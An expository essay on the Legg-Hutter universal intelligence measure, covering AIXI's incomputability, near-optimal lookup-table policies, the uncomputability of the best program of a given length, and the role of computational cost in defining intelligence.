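# Maximising Legg-Hutter universal intelligence with an explicit program, and the place of computational cost in measures of intelligence

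## The Legg-Hutter measure and what it means to maximise it

The Legg-Hutter measure, also known as universal intelligence, is a mathematical definition of intelligence. It applies to any agent, meaning any system that receives information and acts on it, such as a person, a dog, a chess computer or an algorithm on paper. It assigns each agent a single number, Υ (the Greek capital upsilon), which is the agent's expected reward across all environments that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments given more weight. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed definitions from psychologists and AI researchers into one sentence: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formula for Υ expresses that sentence mathematically.

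Marcus Hutter had already devised AIXI, a theoretical agent that learns and plans with unlimited computing power, and an ordering of agents with AIXI at the top. Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), presents the measure as another form of that ordering. Hutter points out in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) that intelligence comes in degrees, so a scale for sorting agents is more natural than a yes-or-no test. The scale is still in use. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, treats "Universal AI" as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence.

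The Legg-Hutter measure has a maximum. Whether anyone could write a program that reaches it depends on exactly what the formula measures and on what "could write" means.

### Actions, percepts and rewards

Legg and Hutter model an agent and its environment as exchanging signals. In each cycle, the agent sends an action from a finite set, such as left, right, up and down. The environment returns a percept, made up of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is all the actions and percepts so far. A policy (π) maps every possible history to the agent's next action. An environment (μ) determines the probability of each percept, given the history and the latest action.

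The reward is the only way to give the agent a goal. Legg and Hutter use rewards because an arbitrary machine may not understand instructions, just as a trainer gives a dog treats because he cannot explain the trick to it. In their example, two coins are tossed in each cycle, and the player earns a reward of 1 for correctly guessing the number of heads (0, 1 or 2). If the coins are fair, always guessing 1 earns an average of 0.5 per cycle, while choosing among the three answers at random earns an average of one third. If the coins are biased, a good player keeps count of the results and changes its guess accordingly.

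The value of a policy π in an environment μ, written V(π, μ), is the total reward the policy is expected to earn there. Because the interaction never ends, a policy that earns half a point per cycle and one that earns a third of a point both have infinite totals, so comparing totals doesn't show that the first is better.

One remedy is discounting: later rewards count for less. Choose weights γ₁, γ₂, γ₃ and so on whose sum Γ is finite, and let

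V(π, μ) = (1/Γ) × the expected value of (γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + γ₃r₃ + …),

where r₁, r₂, r₃ are the rewards in successive cycles. Division by Γ keeps the value between 0 and 1. The commonest choice shrinks the weight by a constant factor per cycle. With a factor of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 ten cycles ahead counts as about 0.42, and a hundred cycles ahead as about 0.004. Legg and Hutter disliked this for a definition that was supposed to be universal, because the factor fixes how far ahead it pays to plan (about 20 cycles here) and for every such horizon some task needs a longer one. Five moves ahead will do for noughts and crosses but not for chess.

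So Legg and Hutter restrict the environments instead, admitting only those whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. In one of their examples, the agent receives a reward of 2^(−k) in cycle k whenever its action differs from its previous one. V(π, μ) is then the expected sum of rewards, and no discount is needed.

A finite total reward does not guarantee that a best policy exists. Suppose an agent that first presses "stop" in cycle k receives a reward of 1 − 1/k, and there are no other rewards. The total is always below 1, but stopping one cycle later always earns more, and an agent that never stops gets nothing, so no policy is best. If rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.95 per cycle, later rewards count for less, and the best policy is to stop in cycle 5. The sections below use discounting in the general form that Leike and Hutter adopt in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of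 Optimality* (2015).

### Weighting the environments

To capture the "wide range", Υ adds up an agent's values over all computable environments, meaning all those whose probabilities some program can calculate. These environments can be random. For example, a very short program can output a probability of one half for each side of a coin, even though nobody can predict the toss.

There are infinitely many such environments, so a plain average is impossible, because any equal positive weights would sum to infinity. Some environments must therefore count more than others. Legg and Hutter choose the weights using Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers but gives 58 next, which would be marked wrong on an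 intelligence test. Giving simple environments more weight favours agents that, on average, bet on simple explanations.

Legg and Hutter measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object on a fixed universal computer, the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A long random string has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string itself can print it. The complexity of an environment μ is the length of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit of complexity halves the environment's weight, so μ receives the weight 2^(−K(μ)). This is the probability of producing its shortest program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. No program that the reference machine accepts is the beginning of another, so the weights sum to at most 1.

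The whole formula is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ.

Each environment's weight depends on its complexity, not on how hard it is to do well in. A complex environment can be easy, for example if it returns full reward whatever the agent does.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for these weights. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. Some such bias is unavoidable. If the weights have a finite sum, all but finitely many environments must together have very little weight, so choosing different weights can only change which few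 environments dominate. Which environments count as simple also depends on the reference machine, and a later section shows how badly this can undermine the measure.

### A toy case

Suppose only three environments existed, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. The first rewards pressing one particular button, the second rewards alternating between two buttons, and the third is a small board game. Two policies, a generalist and a specialist, play all three. The generalist learns simple patterns but plays the board game poorly. The specialist plays the board game perfectly but earns rewards in the other two environments only by luck. The values in this example are invented.

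| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Generalist's value | Specialist's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One button | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Alternation | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Board game | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The generalist scores 0.2 + 0.075 + 0.003, or about 0.278. The specialist scores 0.1 + 0.0375 + 0.031, or about 0.169. A plain average would put the specialist ahead, 0.57 to 0.50.

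Legg and Hutter apply the same reasoning to real and imagined agents. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue ranks below a crude learner that records which action has been best rewarded after each observation, because Deep Blue only plays chess, which is one fairly complex environment among very many. A learner that also remembers its last two actions ranks higher, since it can learn to alternate between actions, and one that also looks two rewards ahead ranks higher still.

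The sum is also the agent's expected reward when one of the three environments is drawn at random, with probabilities 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32, and the agent is not told which. With the remaining probability, the agent gets no reward. If all computable environments are included, the draw behaves like a single environment, the universal mixture (ξ). Υ(π) is then the value of π in ξ, so maximising Υ means finding the policy with the highest value in ξ.

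A policy therefore has to act before it can know which environment it is in. If the toy case is changed so that the first action determines all the reward, with left earning full reward in the 2-bit environment and right earning full reward in the other two, then going left scores 8/32 and going right scores 5/32. The best policy goes left and gets nothing in two of the three environments. AIXI makes this kind of trade-off optimally over the entire mixture. Even AIXI scores less than 1, as Leike and Hutter note, because one computable environment always gives reward 0, whatever the policy does. Another always gives reward 1, so every policy scores more than 0.

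### Policies and programs

Υ assigns a score to each policy, which is a map from histories to actions. A person can write down a program, which is a finite string of bits that computes a policy on a stated machine. Many programs compute the same policy and therefore have the same score. For example, one program may calculate each action while another looks it up in a huge table, but they compute the same policy if their actions agree after every history. Some policies are not computed by any program, because programs are finite strings and can all be listed, while there are too many maps from histories to actions to list.

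*Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, has a convenient notation for distinguishing the best program from the best policy. For a fixed machine M, A(Q) is the policy that M computes when loaded with the program Q, and Q*(n) is the program of at most n bits whose policy has the highest Υ. AIXI has the highest Υ of all policies, while Q*(n) is chosen from a finite set of programs.

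### What programs can and cannot compute

A function is computable if some program halts with the right answer on every input. If the answer is a real number, the program need only approximate it as closely as requested. The standard example of a task no program can do is the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Suppose a program H always decided this correctly. Then we could write a program D that runs H on D's own text and does the opposite, looping forever if H returns "stops" and stopping if H returns "runs forever". H would be wrong about D, so no such H can exist.

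Kolmogorov complexity has the same problem. To prove that the shortest program for a string has 50 bits, one must rule out every shorter program, but some of those may still be running without having printed anything, and no general method can determine whether they ever will. One can run all programs in parallel and record the shortest that has produced the string so far. Its length is an estimate of K that can only fall, so the corresponding estimate of the weight 2^(−K) can only rise. Both eventually reach their true values, but one cannot tell in general when they have.

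A quantity is lower semicomputable if a program can approach it from below in this way, without anyone being able to tell how close it has come. The universal mixture is lower semicomputable. Limit computability is a looser condition that allows the program's estimates to go up and down before they settle. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, compare such a program to an "anytime algorithm", which one can interrupt at any moment for a provisional answer. The answer is nearly right after a long enough run, but no one knows how long is enough.

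### Four questions about the top of the scale

"Can a program maximise Υ?" runs together four questions, and the answers differ.

With discounting, a best policy exists. Leike and Hutter assume finitely many actions and percepts, rewards between 0 and 1, and discount weights with a finite sum. Under these conditions, every environment in their class has an optimal policy. Their class is slightly larger than Legg and Hutter's because it includes lower semicomputable environments, which may at some point stop sending percepts. The universal mixture belongs to this class, so it has an optimal policy too.

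No program computes this policy for an agent with an endless future, because AIXI is not computable. If only the first m cycles count, such a program exists for an almost trivial reason. Only finitely many policies differ within m cycles, each amounts to a finite table, and a program that contains the best table computes the best policy. Leike and Hutter consider this unhelpful and ask instead for a single program that takes any m and returns the best policy for it. For at least one reference machine, no such program exists.

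Computable policies can come arbitrarily close to the highest score, even with an endless future. A policy that copies AIXI for the first k cycles and then does anything at all loses at most the share of the discount weights that lies beyond cycle k. With a discount factor of 0.95, that share drops below 0.01 after 90 cycles. A program can store the copied actions in a finite table. But even with only two possible percepts per cycle, a table for 90 cycles needs more than 10²⁷ entries.

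Finding the right entries, and knowing that they are right, would be a harder problem than size. A program can exist without anyone being able to identify it. For any unsettled yes-or-no question in mathematics, one of two one-line programs, one printing "yes" and the other "no", gives the correct answer, but nobody knows which. Similarly, Q*(n) must exist, because there are fewer than 2^(n+1) strings of at most n bits, and at least one of the programs among them has the highest score. The LessWrong essay nevertheless remarks that Q*(n) seems to be uncomputable in general, meaning that no single procedure can produce the program for every n. Even computing a given program's score may be impossible. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) considers a version of the measure with negative rewards, and argues that a method for computing just the sign of Υ would, with suitably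 chosen agents, solve the halting problem.

### A definition and not a test

Legg and Hutter offered Υ as a definition of intelligence, not as a practical test, and said plainly that its value is not computable. They defend separating the definition from the test by comparing intelligence to randomness. If "random" meant "passes this list of statistical tests", someone could build a patterned sequence that passes every test on the list. They think it is better to define the ideal cleanly and then improve the tests. For Υ, they suggest trying an agent on a large sample of simulated environments and replacing K with a computable alternative such as Levin's Kt complexity, which counts a program's running time as well as its length. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), a later attempt at such a test, also acknowledges that Υ is unsuitable for evaluating real agents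 directly.

The running time in Kt is that of the environment's program. The formula for Υ does not include the agent's computing time, and it counts cycles rather than seconds. Two programs that compute the same policy therefore have the same Υ, even if one takes a second to choose each action and the other takes a million years.

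## AIXI: the best policy, which no program computes exactly

A policy's Υ is its value in the universal mixture ξ, and AIXI is defined as the policy with the highest such value. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes AIXI as Bayes-optimal for its weights, meaning that no policy earns more on average when the environment is drawn at random with those weights as probabilities.

AIXI's top rank is no evidence that the measure captures intelligence, because the measure grew out of an ordering that already had AIXI at the top. AIXI ranks first only if it uses the same reference machine as the measure.

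### Averaging and maximising

To choose an action, AIXI looks ahead through every possible future. Wherever the agent has to act, the calculation takes the action with the highest value. Wherever the environment responds, it takes the average over the possible percepts, using the probabilities that ξ gives them. The two operations alternate until the last cycle that counts. For a lifetime of m cycles, and environments that never stop early, the best achievable value is

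max over a₁ of Σ over e₁ of … max over a_m of Σ over e_m of ξ(e₁…e_m | a₁…a_m) × (γ₁r₁ + … + γ_m r_m) / Γ,

where a₁ is the first action, e₁ the first percept and r₁ the reward in that percept. For an endless future, m goes to infinity.

Suppose only two environments exist, each with a left and a right button. In the first, which has weight 1/4, pressing left always gives a reward of 0.5 and pressing right gives nothing. In the second, which has weight 1/8, left also gives 0.5 but right gives 1. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the environments probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Rewards are not discounted.

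With one cycle to go, left is worth 0.5 and right is worth 1/3 on average, so the best action is left. With three cycles to go, the best action is right. Pressing right earns only 1/3 on average, but it reveals which environment the agent is in. After a reward of 0, the agent should press left twice, which earns 1, and after a reward of 1, it should press right twice, which earns 2. The last two cycles are therefore worth 4/3 on average, for a total of 5/3. Pressing left first earns 0.5 and reveals nothing, and the remaining two cycles are then worth at most 1 on average, for a total of 1.5. With exactly two cycles to go, both buttons are worth 1. AIXI may then press either, so there can be more than one AIXI policy.

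AIXI needs no separate rule for when to explore, because it handles the trade-off between exploring and collecting rewards implicitly, as Genewein and colleagues describe. But it experiments only while it expects to gain at least as much reward as it gives up, so it may never discover a better action. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, explains that AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy but not necessarily those of actions it never takes. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), researchers once conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in every computable environment, but this turned out to be false for some choices of the weights. A policy with the highest Υ has the best weighted average reward across environments, but it can still do badly in particular ones.

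The real AIXI performs this calculation with all computable environments at once. With two actions and two percepts, there are about 10⁵⁴ possible futures of 90 cycles. A program could still work through them all, because computability sets no limit on running time. The obstacle is that ξ is only lower semicomputable. This alone does not prove that AIXI is incomputable, since a program might conceivably find the right actions without computing the exact values behind them.

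### Why no program computes AIXI

Leike and Hutter prove that no program computes AIXI's policy exactly for an agent with an endless future, using an argument much like the one for the halting problem. Suppose that some program P does compute it. Then we can build an environment μ that contains a copy of P. In each cycle, μ runs P on the history so far and compares the result with the agent's action. The reward is 0 until the two first differ, then 1 in that cycle and every later one. Since P always halts, μ is computable, so it has some positive weight w in the mixture.

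When AIXI acts in μ, its actions always agree with P's, so it earns 0 for ever. It also comes to expect 0. The probability that ξ gives to the first t rewards all being 0 can only fall as t grows, but it never falls below w, because μ alone contributes w to it. It therefore levels off at a positive number, and once it has nearly done so, ξ gives further zeros a probability close to 1. AIXI's expected future reward thus sinks towards 0, and in some cycle it drops below w.

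If the environment is μ, an action other than P's in that cycle earns a reward of 1 in every cycle from then on. Since μ has predicted every percept correctly so far, its probability is still at least w. The other action is therefore worth at least w, which is more than AIXI expects from continuing as before. AIXI always takes an action with the highest expected value, so it would not take P's action here. This contradicts the assumption that P computes AIXI, so no program computes AIXI.

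The proof works for every reference machine, because it only requires each computable environment to have positive weight. It also covers any other policy that ties with AIXI for the highest Υ. As Leike notes, a policy with the best possible value at the start must act optimally after every history it can reach, and the proof uses only those histories.

If AIXI were computable, some computable environments could simulate it and anticipate everything it did. AIXI avoids this only by being more powerful than every environment it considers. When two such agents meet, each is part of the other's environment. Neither is computable, so AIXI's guarantees about computable environments do not apply. Leike discusses this as the "grain of truth" problem, the problem of finding a large class of policies that also contains the agents that learn about that class.

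### The finite-lifetime exception

The proof requires that rewards never stop counting. Discounting by a constant factor meets this condition because the weights shrink but never reach zero. With a factor of 0.95, a reward in cycle 1,000 counts about 5 × 10⁻²³ times as much as one at the start. Contributions this small are enough to keep every computable policy from reaching the exact maximum.

If the agent's lifetime is finite, the conclusion fails. With two actions, two percepts and a lifetime of three cycles, a policy is a table with seven entries: one for the first action, two for the second (one for each possible first percept) and four for the third. At least one of the 2⁷ = 128 possible tables has the highest Υ, and a very short program can contain it.

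The adversarial environment no longer produces a contradiction, because the agent may run out of time before its expected reward drops below w. μ also now has to contain the whole table, so its description can be very long and w extremely small.

Leike and Hutter state in *Bad Universal Priors* that no computable policy reaches the highest or the lowest score. They do not repeat there that the lifetime must be infinite, but the statement needs this condition because their definitions also allow finite lifetimes.

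No general method can find the best table for a given lifetime, because that requires comparing the tables' values in ξ, which a program can only approximate.

### How far AIXI is from being computable

Some uncomputable problems are harder than others. Logicians sort problems by difficulty into levels called the arithmetical hierarchy, where each level includes the ones below it. Level 1 contains the problems that ordinary programs solve. Level 2 contains those that a program could solve with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given ordinary program halts. These are exactly the limit-computable problems. Level 3 allows a stronger oracle, which does the same for programs that use a halting oracle, and so on.

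Leike and Hutter regard level 2 as the highest acceptable level for a theoretical ideal, because ordinary programs cannot even approach the answers to problems beyond it. They and Leike arrive at the following upper limits for agents with an endless future:

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which is computable and never stops | Level 2 | Level 1 |
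| AIXI, counting all rewards | Level 3 | Level 2 |
| AIXI, as Hutter defined it in 2005 | Level 4 | Level 3 |

An exactly optimal policy is one level harder to compute than a nearly optimal one because of ties. Suppose a program's current estimates for the left and right buttons are 0.5001 and 0.5002. If the true values differ, better estimates will eventually show which is larger. If the true values are equal, as in the two-cycle example above, the order of the estimates may keep switching forever, so the program never settles on an action. A nearly optimal policy does not have to detect ties. It estimates each value closely enough and takes the action with the highest estimate, since the choice between nearly equal values hardly matters. The permitted error can shrink over time at any computable rate.

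Hutter's original definition is a level higher because some environments in the mixture may stop sending percepts, and the definition counts only the rewards in histories that continue for ever. Leike and Hutter show that this can lead to strange choices. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment stops, and another gives a tiny reward, after which the environment continues for ever but gives no further reward. The original definition favours the second action. Counting every reward received corrects this and also lowers AIXI by a level.

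For every reference machine, AIXI is above level 1. Sharper lower limits are known only for specially constructed machines. On one of them, even a nearly optimal AIXI has to solve the halting problem. Leike and Hutter give weight 1/2 to an environment that behaves like the original mixture ξ until the observations spell out a number n. The agent then has two relevant actions. The first earns a reward of 1/2 in every later cycle. After the second, the environment runs the nth program and sends nothing until that program halts. If it halts, the agent receives a reward of 1 in every later cycle. The mixture ξ itself has weight 1/8, too little to change which action is better. The values of the two actions differ by at least 1/8, so a policy that is always within 1/9 of the optimum must take the second action exactly when the nth program halts, which no program can do for every n.

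### Copying AIXI for k cycles

This is consistent with the fact that computable policies come arbitrarily close to the highest Υ, because Υ depends only on the value at the start. In the hierarchy results, a policy must be within ε of the optimum after every possible history, and a policy that starts within ε of the best can later do very badly.

Leike and Hutter prove the theorem in *Bad Universal Priors*. For any error ε > 0, there is a k such that the discount weights after cycle k add up to less than a fraction ε of their total, Γ. A policy that copies AIXI from a finite table for k cycles, then repeats one arbitrary action forever, has the same expected rewards as AIXI up to cycle k in every environment. Even if one policy earned 1 in every later cycle and the other earned 0, their values would differ by less than ε in each environment, and so would Υ, the weighted sum of those values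 across environments.

The proof works for any policy in place of AIXI, so computable policies also come arbitrarily close to every other score that some policy achieves, including the lowest possible one. Between the lowest and highest scores, there may be ranges that no policy can reach. For example, if nearly all the weight belongs to an environment where the first action determines whether every reward is 1 or 0, all scores lie near the top or bottom.

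With a discount factor of 0.95, the cycles after cycle k carry 0.95ᵏ of the total weight, so an error below 0.01 requires copying 90 cycles. The agent's own past actions follow from the table, so the table needs only one entry for each possible sequence of percepts. With two possible percepts, there is one entry for the first cycle, two for the second, four for the third and 2⁸⁹ for the ninetieth. The total is 2⁹⁰ − 1, or about 1.2 × 10²⁷. A machine that wrote a billion entries per second would need about 39 billion years.

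Reducing the error to 0.001 takes 135 cycles and makes the table about 35 trillion times as large. Keeping the error at 0.01 but raising the discount factor to 0.99, so that the agent has to plan further ahead, takes 459 cycles and about 2⁴⁵⁹ entries. Genewein and colleagues similarly observe that algorithms that approximate AIXI score better with more computing power, but that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains. A table is a wasteful way to write down a policy, and a much shorter program may do as well. The next section covers how well the best program of at most n bits, Q*(n), can do.

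The proof is short for Legg and Hutter's original version, which has no discounting. A policy's expected rewards have a finite sum, so for some k the expected rewards after cycle k add up to less than ε, and copying the policy for the first k cycles loses less than ε. If there is no best policy, one can copy a policy whose score is as close as desired to the upper limit.

### Filling in the table

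Each entry in the table is AIXI's action after some history, so filling in the table requires already knowing those actions. No single program can generate the table of AIXI's actions in the first k cycles for every k, because such a program would compute AIXI, which is incomputable.

A program can still search for good tables. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove that the highest achievable value is lower semicomputable if rewards are never negative and can be 0. A program can work through many policies in parallel, raise its estimate of each one's value as it learns more about the environments, and keep track of the highest estimate so far. It could establish, for example, that a certain table scores at least 0.3.

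It could not establish in general that the table's score is close to the highest possible, because that would require an upper bound on other tables' scores. A short program that has produced no output so far may still describe an environment in which another table does much better. With negative rewards, even the estimate from below can fail, as Wyeth and Hutter show. A later section describes AIXItl, an explicit program that relies on proofs of such estimates.

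### A lookup table on a scale of intelligence

A program that only looks up entries in the 90-cycle table scores within 0.01 of AIXI. Leike and Hutter write that one can do well on the measure "simply by memorizing what AIXI would do" for long enough.

A policy can score within 0.01 of the top and still earn nothing in an environment where AIXI earns the full reward. For example, an environment with a complexity of 7 bits has a weight of 1/128, so a policy that earns nothing there and matches AIXI everywhere else scores only about 0.008 below AIXI. The table, however, loses at most 0.01 relative to AIXI in every environment.

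From cycle 91 onwards, the agent repeats one action whatever happens, but it loses almost no value because of the discount. Asymptotic optimality, a rival standard that Leike examines, requires a policy's value to approach the best possible value as time goes on, so no finite number of cycles matters. An agent could do nothing useful for a million years and still meet this standard, while the 90-cycle table would fail it. Leike nevertheless considers asymptotic optimality the only criterion he examined that is both non-trivial and independent of how one weights the environments.

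The table's high score is correct under Legg and Hutter's definition, which concerns only the ability to achieve goals. For 90 cycles, the table's actions depend on past percepts exactly as AIXI's do, so it adapts to a biased coin, for instance, as well as AIXI does. Anyone who thinks intelligence depends on how a system arrives at its actions will see the table as a counterexample to Υ.

That answer is consistent, but the size of such a table and the work of filling it in make it unusable, and neither affects Υ.

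## The best program of at most n bits

Vanessa Kosoy, writing as Squark, asked in *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* for Q*(n), the highest-scoring program of at most n bits. She objected that Legg and Hutter set no limit on an agent's computing. The remedy, which she credited to Orseau and Ring, is to score programs on a fixed machine M.

### Why a best program exists

A best program exists because there are only finitely many candidates, provided there is at least one. Some programs run for ever without choosing an action. Kosoy's machine handles these by reading an action off a register at fixed intervals, whether or not the program has finished. But Υ counts cycles and not seconds, so it is simpler to let the machine wait for each action and to disqualify any program that ever fails to choose one. "Always press left" is a short program that qualifies, so once n is large enough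 to include it, there is a best program, possibly tied with others.

Disqualifying silent programs ensures that every candidate's policy is computable, which the next proof relies on. If silence counted as pressing left instead, a program could run some other program and press right if it halts. If the other program never halted, the first would stay silent, which would count as left. The resulting policy would answer a halting question correctly every time, which no computable policy can do.

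### Why no program can find it for every n

Kosoy does not prove that Q*(n) is uncomputable, but a proof follows from two of Leike and Hutter's results: computable policies come arbitrarily close to the highest Υ, and no computable policy reaches it if the agent's future is endless.

Suppose a program G could turn any n into Q*(n). Then we could write another program that contains G and n, runs G on n, and follows the same policy as the program G returns, so it would get the same score as Q*(n). This program would be short. Writing each binary digit of n twice, then an unequal pair to mark the end, takes only about 2 log₂ n bits, and the rest of the program has a length c that doesn't depend on n.

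Suppose c is 1,000. A million has 20 binary digits, so a program of 1,040 bits would match Q*(1,000,000). The number 1,040 has 11 binary digits, so a program of 1,022 bits would match Q*(1,040). The number 1,022 has 10, so a program of 1,020 bits would match Q*(1,022). Every larger starting point also leads down to 1,020, so no program of any length would score higher than Q*(1,020).

Some programs come arbitrarily close to the highest Υ, so Q*(1,020) would have to reach it. No computable policy does, so G cannot exist. A different c changes only the length at which the descent stops.

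No program can print an endless list of increasing lengths with a best program for each, even if the list skips some lengths. If one did, the program in position i could be specified by the list-printing program and i, which takes about 2 log₂ i + c bits. The listed lengths grow at least as fast as i, so for large i this is fewer bits than the previous length on the list. The program in position i would then score no higher than the one before it, so the scores would stop rising, which is the same contradiction. A proof system that proves only true statements can therefore identify Q*(n) for only finitely many n, because otherwise a program could search through its proofs and print such a list.

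An endless future is essential here. With a fixed lifetime of m cycles, some program contains the best table of actions, and Q*(n) need not change once n reaches that program's length. A program can store this answer and the finitely many earlier ones, and so compute Q*(n) for every n, even if nobody knows which program it is.

The proof also assumes a machine that waits for the program to choose each action. On Kosoy's original machine, a program that first had to work out Q*(n) would miss the deadlines for its early actions and would therefore not have the same policy as Q*(n). The argument does not settle whether Q*(n) is computable on a machine with a clock.

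### Replacing the table with 100 bits

With a discount factor of 0.95, a table of AIXI's actions for 90 cycles scores within 0.01 of the maximum. The table needs about 10²⁷ entries, but a far shorter program scores just as well.

A program can approximate the universal mixture ξ from below, but it needs extra information to determine when the approximation is good enough. One stored number can supply this. Suppose there are two actions, and let S be the sum of the probabilities that ξ gives to every sequence of percepts after every equally long sequence of actions, for lengths 1 to 90. For any one sequence of actions, the probabilities add up to at most 1, so S is no larger than the number of action sequences, 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2⁹⁰, which is less than 2⁹¹. This limit doesn't depend on the number of possible percepts, although having more percepts makes the table of probabilities much larger.

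The program stores the largest multiple of 1/512 that lies strictly below S. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It raises its estimates of all these probabilities until they add up to more than the stored number. This must happen eventually, because the estimates approach S.
2. At that point, no estimate is too high, and all the shortfalls together come to less than 1/512.
3. It treats the estimates as the true probabilities and works out the best actions for 90 cycles by AIXI's method of averaging and maximising.
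4. It takes those actions and afterwards repeats a single action for ever.

The program can lose value relative to AIXI in two ways. First, it can lose at most about 0.0099 on rewards after cycle 90, because they carry 0.95⁹⁰ of the total weight. Second, it can lose a much smaller amount because its estimates fall short. No reward carries more than 0.05 of the total weight, so the shortfalls lower the estimated value of any policy by less than 0.05/512, or about 0.0001, and never raise it. The program's choice has at least as high an estimated value as AIXI's, so its true value over the first 90 cycles is at most about 0.0001 lower. The total loss is therefore less than 0.01.

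The stored number needs 91 bits before the binary point and 9 after it, 100 in all. The rest of the program is fixed code that runs through the environments and does the calculation. The length of this code depends on the machine M.

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) uses the same device to predict sequences of bits. The predictor stores the number of programs of at most n bits that never stop producing output. It runs every program of at most n bits until that many have produced enough output, and ignores the rest. Storing the number takes only about n + 2 log₂ n bits, because there are fewer than 2^(n+1) programs of at most n bits.

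### One of 128 programs

S covers all 2⁹⁰ courses of action, which is more than a good score requires. The stored number can instead be the highest Υ, because a program can approach that value from below if rewards are never negative, as Leike and Hutter also show.

Suppose the program stores the largest multiple of 1/128 strictly below the highest Υ, which takes 7 bits. The program works through finite tables of every size, raising its estimate of each one's score, and stops at the first table whose estimate exceeds the stored number. Such a table exists because the scores of finite tables come arbitrarily close to the maximum. The chosen table's score is within 1/128, or about 0.008, of AIXI's.

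Each further stored bit halves the maximum possible loss. If the fixed code has length c, Q*(n) is below the highest Υ by at most about 2^(−(n − c)), ignoring the few bits needed to mark where the stored number ends. The best program's score therefore approaches AIXI's very quickly as n grows, though no program reaches it.

There are only 128 numbers of 7 bits, so a person could write out the program for each of them. A program whose stored number is at or above the highest Υ searches forever and never acts, while one with a lower number eventually finds a table and stops searching. Of the programs that stop, only the one with the largest stored number is guaranteed to score within 0.01 of the top of the scale. One could run all 128 side by side and see which have stopped so far, but there is no general way to rule out that another will stop later.

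### Why nobody can supply the bits

For any program p, the mixture includes an environment that sends nothing until p halts and then gives a reward of 1 in every cycle, whatever the agent does. This environment adds the same positive amount to every policy's score if p halts, and nothing if it never does.

Suppose a program could calculate the highest Υ to any desired precision. We could then raise a lower bound on it until the remaining gap was smaller than the amount p's environment would add. If p had not halted by then, it never would, because halting later would push the highest Υ above its known value. This would solve the halting problem, so no program can calculate the highest Υ to every precision. The same argument applies to sums like S.

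The highest Υ thus resembles Chaitin's constant, the probability that a program written by tossing coins will halt. Anyone who had the constant's first N bits could determine which programs of up to N bits halt by running all programs until enough had halted to account for those bits. A comment on *Glass box learners want to be black box*, a 2025 essay by Cole Wyeth, suggests storing some of these bits in a predictor. The predictor then uses the time it takes for enough programs to halt as a time limit, and each extra bit on average halves the weight of the programs that the limit wrongly cuts off.

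The first few bits of the highest Υ can still be found for some reference machines. Leike and Hutter describe a mixture that gives 99.9% of the weight to an environment where one first action leads to a reward of 1 for ever and the other to a reward of 0 for ever. The highest Υ is then above 0.999, so its first seven binary digits are all 1. A program that always takes the right first action also scores above 0.999, so no search is needed. With less lopsided weights, even a few bits may depend on whether certain programs halt, and a program can be written to halt only if some mathematical conjecture is false.

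Even with the correct bits, the program would be far too slow to use. With two actions and two percepts, the 100-bit version has to estimate about 2 × 10⁵⁴ probabilities. At a billion billion per second, a single pass through them would take about 6.5 × 10²⁸ years, and the program may need any number of passes. In general, no computable function of the number of stored bits limits the running time. If one did, a program could run for that long without any stored bits and calculate the highest Υ.

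Kosoy raises a related objection, which she calls the verifiability problem. She argues that natural selection produced human intelligence, so it must be possible to measure intelligence with limited computing resources. Calculating an agent's Υ means simulating environments that may take any amount of computing, which she thinks a definition of real intelligence should not require. Her objection counts against Υ as a description of what evolution selected for, even though Υ was never meant as a practical test.

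### Does the best program look like noise?

*Heresies in the Shadow of the Sequences*, an essay that deliberately leaves out full arguments, makes the stronger claim that the most intelligent agent running on some fixed hardware has unintelligible cognitive structures and source code "indistinguishable from white noise". A reply in the comments suggests defining "most intelligent" by Legg-Hutter intelligence.

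*Glass box learners* gives more of the reasoning, which Wyeth labels intuitive speculation. A maximally compressed object looks like noise because any remaining pattern would allow further compression. This argument can be made exact for Q*(n) on a machine that waits. Suppose Q*(n) could be compressed to m bits. A program consisting of those m bits and a d-bit decompressor could unpack Q*(n) and run it, so it would have the same policy and score at a length of m + d bits. If m + d is less than n, a program shorter than n bits achieves the winning score.

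The shortest program with a given score therefore cannot be compressed by more than about d bits. Q*(n) itself may be longer than necessary. If no program of up to 5,000 bits beats the best 4,000-bit program, then padding that program with a thousand zeros gives another best program of at most 5,000 bits, and this one is easy to compress. But the highest score keeps rising as n grows, because it approaches a maximum that no program reaches. At each of the infinitely many lengths n where it rises, every best program has exactly n bits and cannot be compressed by more than about d bits.

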